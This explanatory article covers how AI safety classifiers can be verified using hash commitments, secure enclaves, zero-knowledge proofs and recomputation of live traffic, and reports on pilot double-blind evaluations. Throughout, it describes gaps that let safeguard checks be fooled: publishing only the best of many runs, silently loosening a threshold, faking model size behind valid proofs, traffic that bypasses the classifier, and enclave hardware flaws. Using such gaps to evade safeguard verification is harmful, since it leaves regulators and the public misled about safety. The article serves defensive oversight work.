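A cryptographic commitment fixes a secret without disclosing it. The company runs a file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Changing anything in the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or make a second file that matches it. Once the company publishes the string, it can't replace the file unnoticed. The company should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only a two-decimal threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, an outsider could discover the threshold by hashing all 101 possible values and looking for a match.

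A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone far away check which program the machine is running.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. A company could use one to prove that its committed classifier gave a particular score to a particular request, while keeping the classifier's weights secret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes systems in which the company has to produce the proof, so it sees every request it proves a score for, including a tester's questions.

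Recomputation is the simplest of the four. Someone with a trusted copy of the model repeats a sample of its calculations and checks whether the results match the originals. This takes few resources, but the person checking must have the copy.

### One test in six steps

Suppose a company wants an independent tester to measure its biology classifier, and the tester has written 400 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless questions. The procedure below combines the designs in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

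1. The company puts the classifier's weights, its threshold and the software around it into one file and publishes the hash. The tester does the same with the questions and their correct labels. Outsiders still have to trust the company that this file is the safeguard customers get, and the tester that the questions are good ones. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor agree the questions with a regulator beforehand.
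2. Both sides approve the program that will run the test, which may output only the four counts. They have to trust whoever reviews the code, because a mistake could let the questions leak. If the company wants to hide some of its own code, an automatic check can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
3. One side rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but gets no other privileges. The chip attests to the software it has loaded, and the attestation includes a fresh number from each side so that nobody can reuse an old one. Both sides now have to trust the chip's manufacturer not to collude with the machine's owner.
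4. Each side encrypts its file with a key from the enclave and uploads it. The enclave stops if either file doesn't match its published hash. From here on, both secrets depend on the hardware having no flaw that would let someone read its memory.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the counts, say 12 harmful requests missed (3%) and 18 harmless questions blocked (1.8%), with a signed certificate that names both hashes. It then erases everything. Readers don't have to trust either side's arithmetic, but they do depend on the tester's labels.
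6. Later checks compare the deployed classifier with the hash. If the company also serves its customers from an enclave, that enclave can refuse to load any other file. If it doesn't, outsiders have to trust the company's word about which file it is running.

A company could still take the test many times and publish only the best certificate. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private model variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If 27 versions of a classifier each had a true miss rate of 5%, and their errors were independent, the best-scoring one would probably miss only about 3% of the 400 harmful requests. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing results in a public log, which solves this problem if the log includes every run.

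### What the enclave prototypes did

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time.

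Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on three public benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves made them use ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs), which run language models much faster. Speed and cost are per token, the word fragments that models read and write:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on a knowledge test | Toxic outputs |
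|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure leaves out the cost of the enclave. Based on the numbers in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12). If the model wrote 300 tokens in reply to each of 1,400 test prompts, the GPU would take 35 minutes and cost 50 cents. The enclave would take about two and a half days and cost $24, which is still far less than any serious audit spends on staff. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

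The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model about a year old, into an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. AVERI tested it with unused prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot showed that organisations will entrust real secrets to such a system, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model is.

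Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says Google can't see the model's responses either. The technical report supports a slightly weaker claim. Nobody outside Google could inspect some of the code that handled the prompts, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source components was too much work. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system exactly, and Google's services sign and verify the attestation.

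Google, the company under test, also owned the cloud. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to cheat. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, but if a developer has a strong reason to cheat, the tester should insist on another company's cloud. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud.

The technical report describes a test of a model. A separate safeguard classifier should be easier to test this way because it is usually much smaller. One with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 16 GB and fits easily in an H100's 80 GB of memory. The largest models need several terabytes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop on verifying AI development that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised, current enclaves are unsuitable for running them at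 scale. A company could therefore have its classifier measured long before its whole system.

The human work in these evaluations now takes longer than the computation. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Standard agreements and ready-made test programs would save time. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

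### Proofs that need no special chip

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but they are very slow. Gong and colleagues cite a system that takes about 25 seconds to prove a calculation by GPT-2. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that another system, applied to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, needs 803 seconds to prove each forward pass, the calculation that produces one token. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

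The method is more practical for safeguards than it looks from these figures, because a classifier that only gives a score needs one forward pass per request. At 803 seconds each, proofs for all 1,400 test questions would take 13 days on one machine, or about a day on 13 machines. A smaller classifier should be quicker. The company would see the questions only after committing to its classifier, so it couldn't tune the classifier to that test, but the tester would need new questions for the next one.

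*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, while keeping proof size and checking time constant. This helps whoever checks the proof, but the company may still take a long time to produce it. The workshop summary reports that researchers have narrowed the gap in speed over the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

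A valid proof shows only that an answer is consistent with the committed weights, not how much computation went into it. Gong and colleagues found that a dishonest provider could advertise a large model, do only the work of a much smaller one, and still produce valid proofs without breaking the cryptography. This would matter a lot to a customer paying for a large model, but it matters less in a safeguard test. The tester measures how many attacks the committed classifier misses, and a small classifier that misses few is acceptable.

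### Whether customers get the tested version

Even an honest company can deploy something different from what it tested. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The fault was in how the service picked words, so a hash of the model's weights alone would still have matched. A safeguard commitment also has to cover the surrounding software.

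Participants at the May workshop gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. The workshop's summary calls this technically tractable and commercially useful, since it also protects a company against tampering by its own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that would tie each output to a specific set of weights.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an open-source filter in an enclave together with an AI agent. Users could request a certificate that a particular answer had gone through the filter. Answers and filter checks took 25–38% longer, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, but still only 19 cents. When the team altered the filter, the certificate or the answer, verification detected the change every time.

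But one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, so a user could have a valid certificate for a filter that misses nearly half of what it should stop. The developer could also jailbreak the filter, since its code is public. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a certificate as proof of safety, and recommend that users demand one for a filter that the research community considers best practice. A certificate that pointed to a measured miss rate, as in the six-step procedure, would be more informative.

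Companies that can't run everything in enclaves could have someone recompute a sample of their live traffic. This is hard because tiny rounding differences can change a model's output. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same input, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers even with random word choice turned off. In their own method, the provider and the checker use the same random numbers, and more than 98% of tokens then match. The method can distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

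Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a company test a compressed copy and certify that it came from the full model. The certificate doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so a developer should measure the safeguard in the form it deploys.

A changed threshold is harder to detect than a compressed model. If the company quietly loosens its classifier's threshold so that 0.2% of requests get a different decision, a checker who recomputes 300 random decisions would have only a 45% chance of noticing, and would need to recompute about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. Logging the scores as well as the decisions wouldn't help by itself, because the scores stay the same, but an attested record of the threshold would reveal the change at once. The enclave that holds the committed file could do the recomputation, so no person would need a copy of the classifier.

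Recomputation also can't find requests that are missing from the log. If one product bypasses the classifier, its traffic may never enter the sample. Testers can partly check for this by sending requests through ordinary accounts on every product. Workshop participants also discussed how to log inputs and outputs securely and completely.

Frequent updates cause a different problem, because a hash changes completely whether the company has retrained the classifier or corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. Publishing separate hashes for the weights, the threshold and the software would show which part changed. The company could then rerun the approved test automatically after each important change, although it would learn a little more about the questions from every published score.

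### Flaws in the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, and according to the workshop summary, most enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious weakness when the company under test, or a cloud provider it controls, houses the machine.

Supporters reply that the attestation shows which version of the chip's internal software is running, so a tester can reject versions with known flaws, and that sealed enclosures can record attempts to open the machine. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust.

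Repeating a test in several enclaves makes the result harder to fake but makes the classifier and the questions easier to steal. If each of three enclaves had an independent 2% chance of being secretly broken, the chance that all three were broken would be 0.02³, or 0.0008%, so they would be very unlikely to agree on a false result. But the chance that at least one could leak the classifier or the questions would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. A company with a very sensitive classifier may reasonably prefer one enclave, while a regulator that mainly fears a false result would prefer three. Ordinary audits also risk leaks, since a careless employee can leak a file from a laptop.

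### People and accounts

An enclave can run a classifier, but it can't include the employee who reviews a flagged conversation or the team that bans an account. A test of the software could count referrals to a reviewer, but it couldn't show whether anyone reads them, or how soon. Measuring whether and when referrals are read takes a timed exercise in the live service, with planted cases that the reviewers can't distinguish from real ones.

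Testing safeguards that depend on an account's history takes extra preparation. The tester could attach an invented history to each request, such as a new account in one case and three years of ordinary coding questions in another. This would measure how the software responds to a history, but bans would need a separate test. Enclave tests would therefore work best as part of the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

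Besides fixed questions, the test could use an automated attacker running inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' design would also let a human red-teamer chat with the model privately. The company couldn't see what help the red-teamer was getting, so it might want an approved monitor in the enclave to end the session if the answers became too dangerous.

### Explaining a surprising score

Suppose the company expects its classifier to miss 3% of harmful requests, but the certificate reports 15%. The classifier may be weak, the tester may have mislabelled some questions, or the software may have cut off long requests before the classifier saw them. The four counts don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither side can see the other's file.

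The two sides can prevent some of this confusion in advance. Trask and colleagues let them exchange mock versions of the model or the questions before the real run, which should expose many software faults. The test could also include a few blatant requests that any working classifier would block. If the classifier missed most of them, the set-up would probably be at fault. Separate counts for each topic or language would help locate a weakness, but counts for very small groups could reveal individual questions.

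Giving the tester more than a score may work better. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI could decrypt and read the model's answers, while Google was not supposed to see them. A safeguard tester could likewise receive the classifier's decision on each question, which reveals no more than an ordinary user would learn by sending the same requests. The company would still not know which questions its classifier had missed, so it couldn't fix the weakness. The tester could help by writing and sharing new examples of the same kind, while keeping the original questions for the next test.

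If this isn't enough, both sides could approve a second program to investigate the failures inside the enclave. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly, and workshop participants raised a similar idea. The summary could leak a question or a detail of the classifier, so somebody would have to check it before release. As a last resort, the company and the tester could show their files to a neutral expert bound to secrecy, but both would have to trust that expert.
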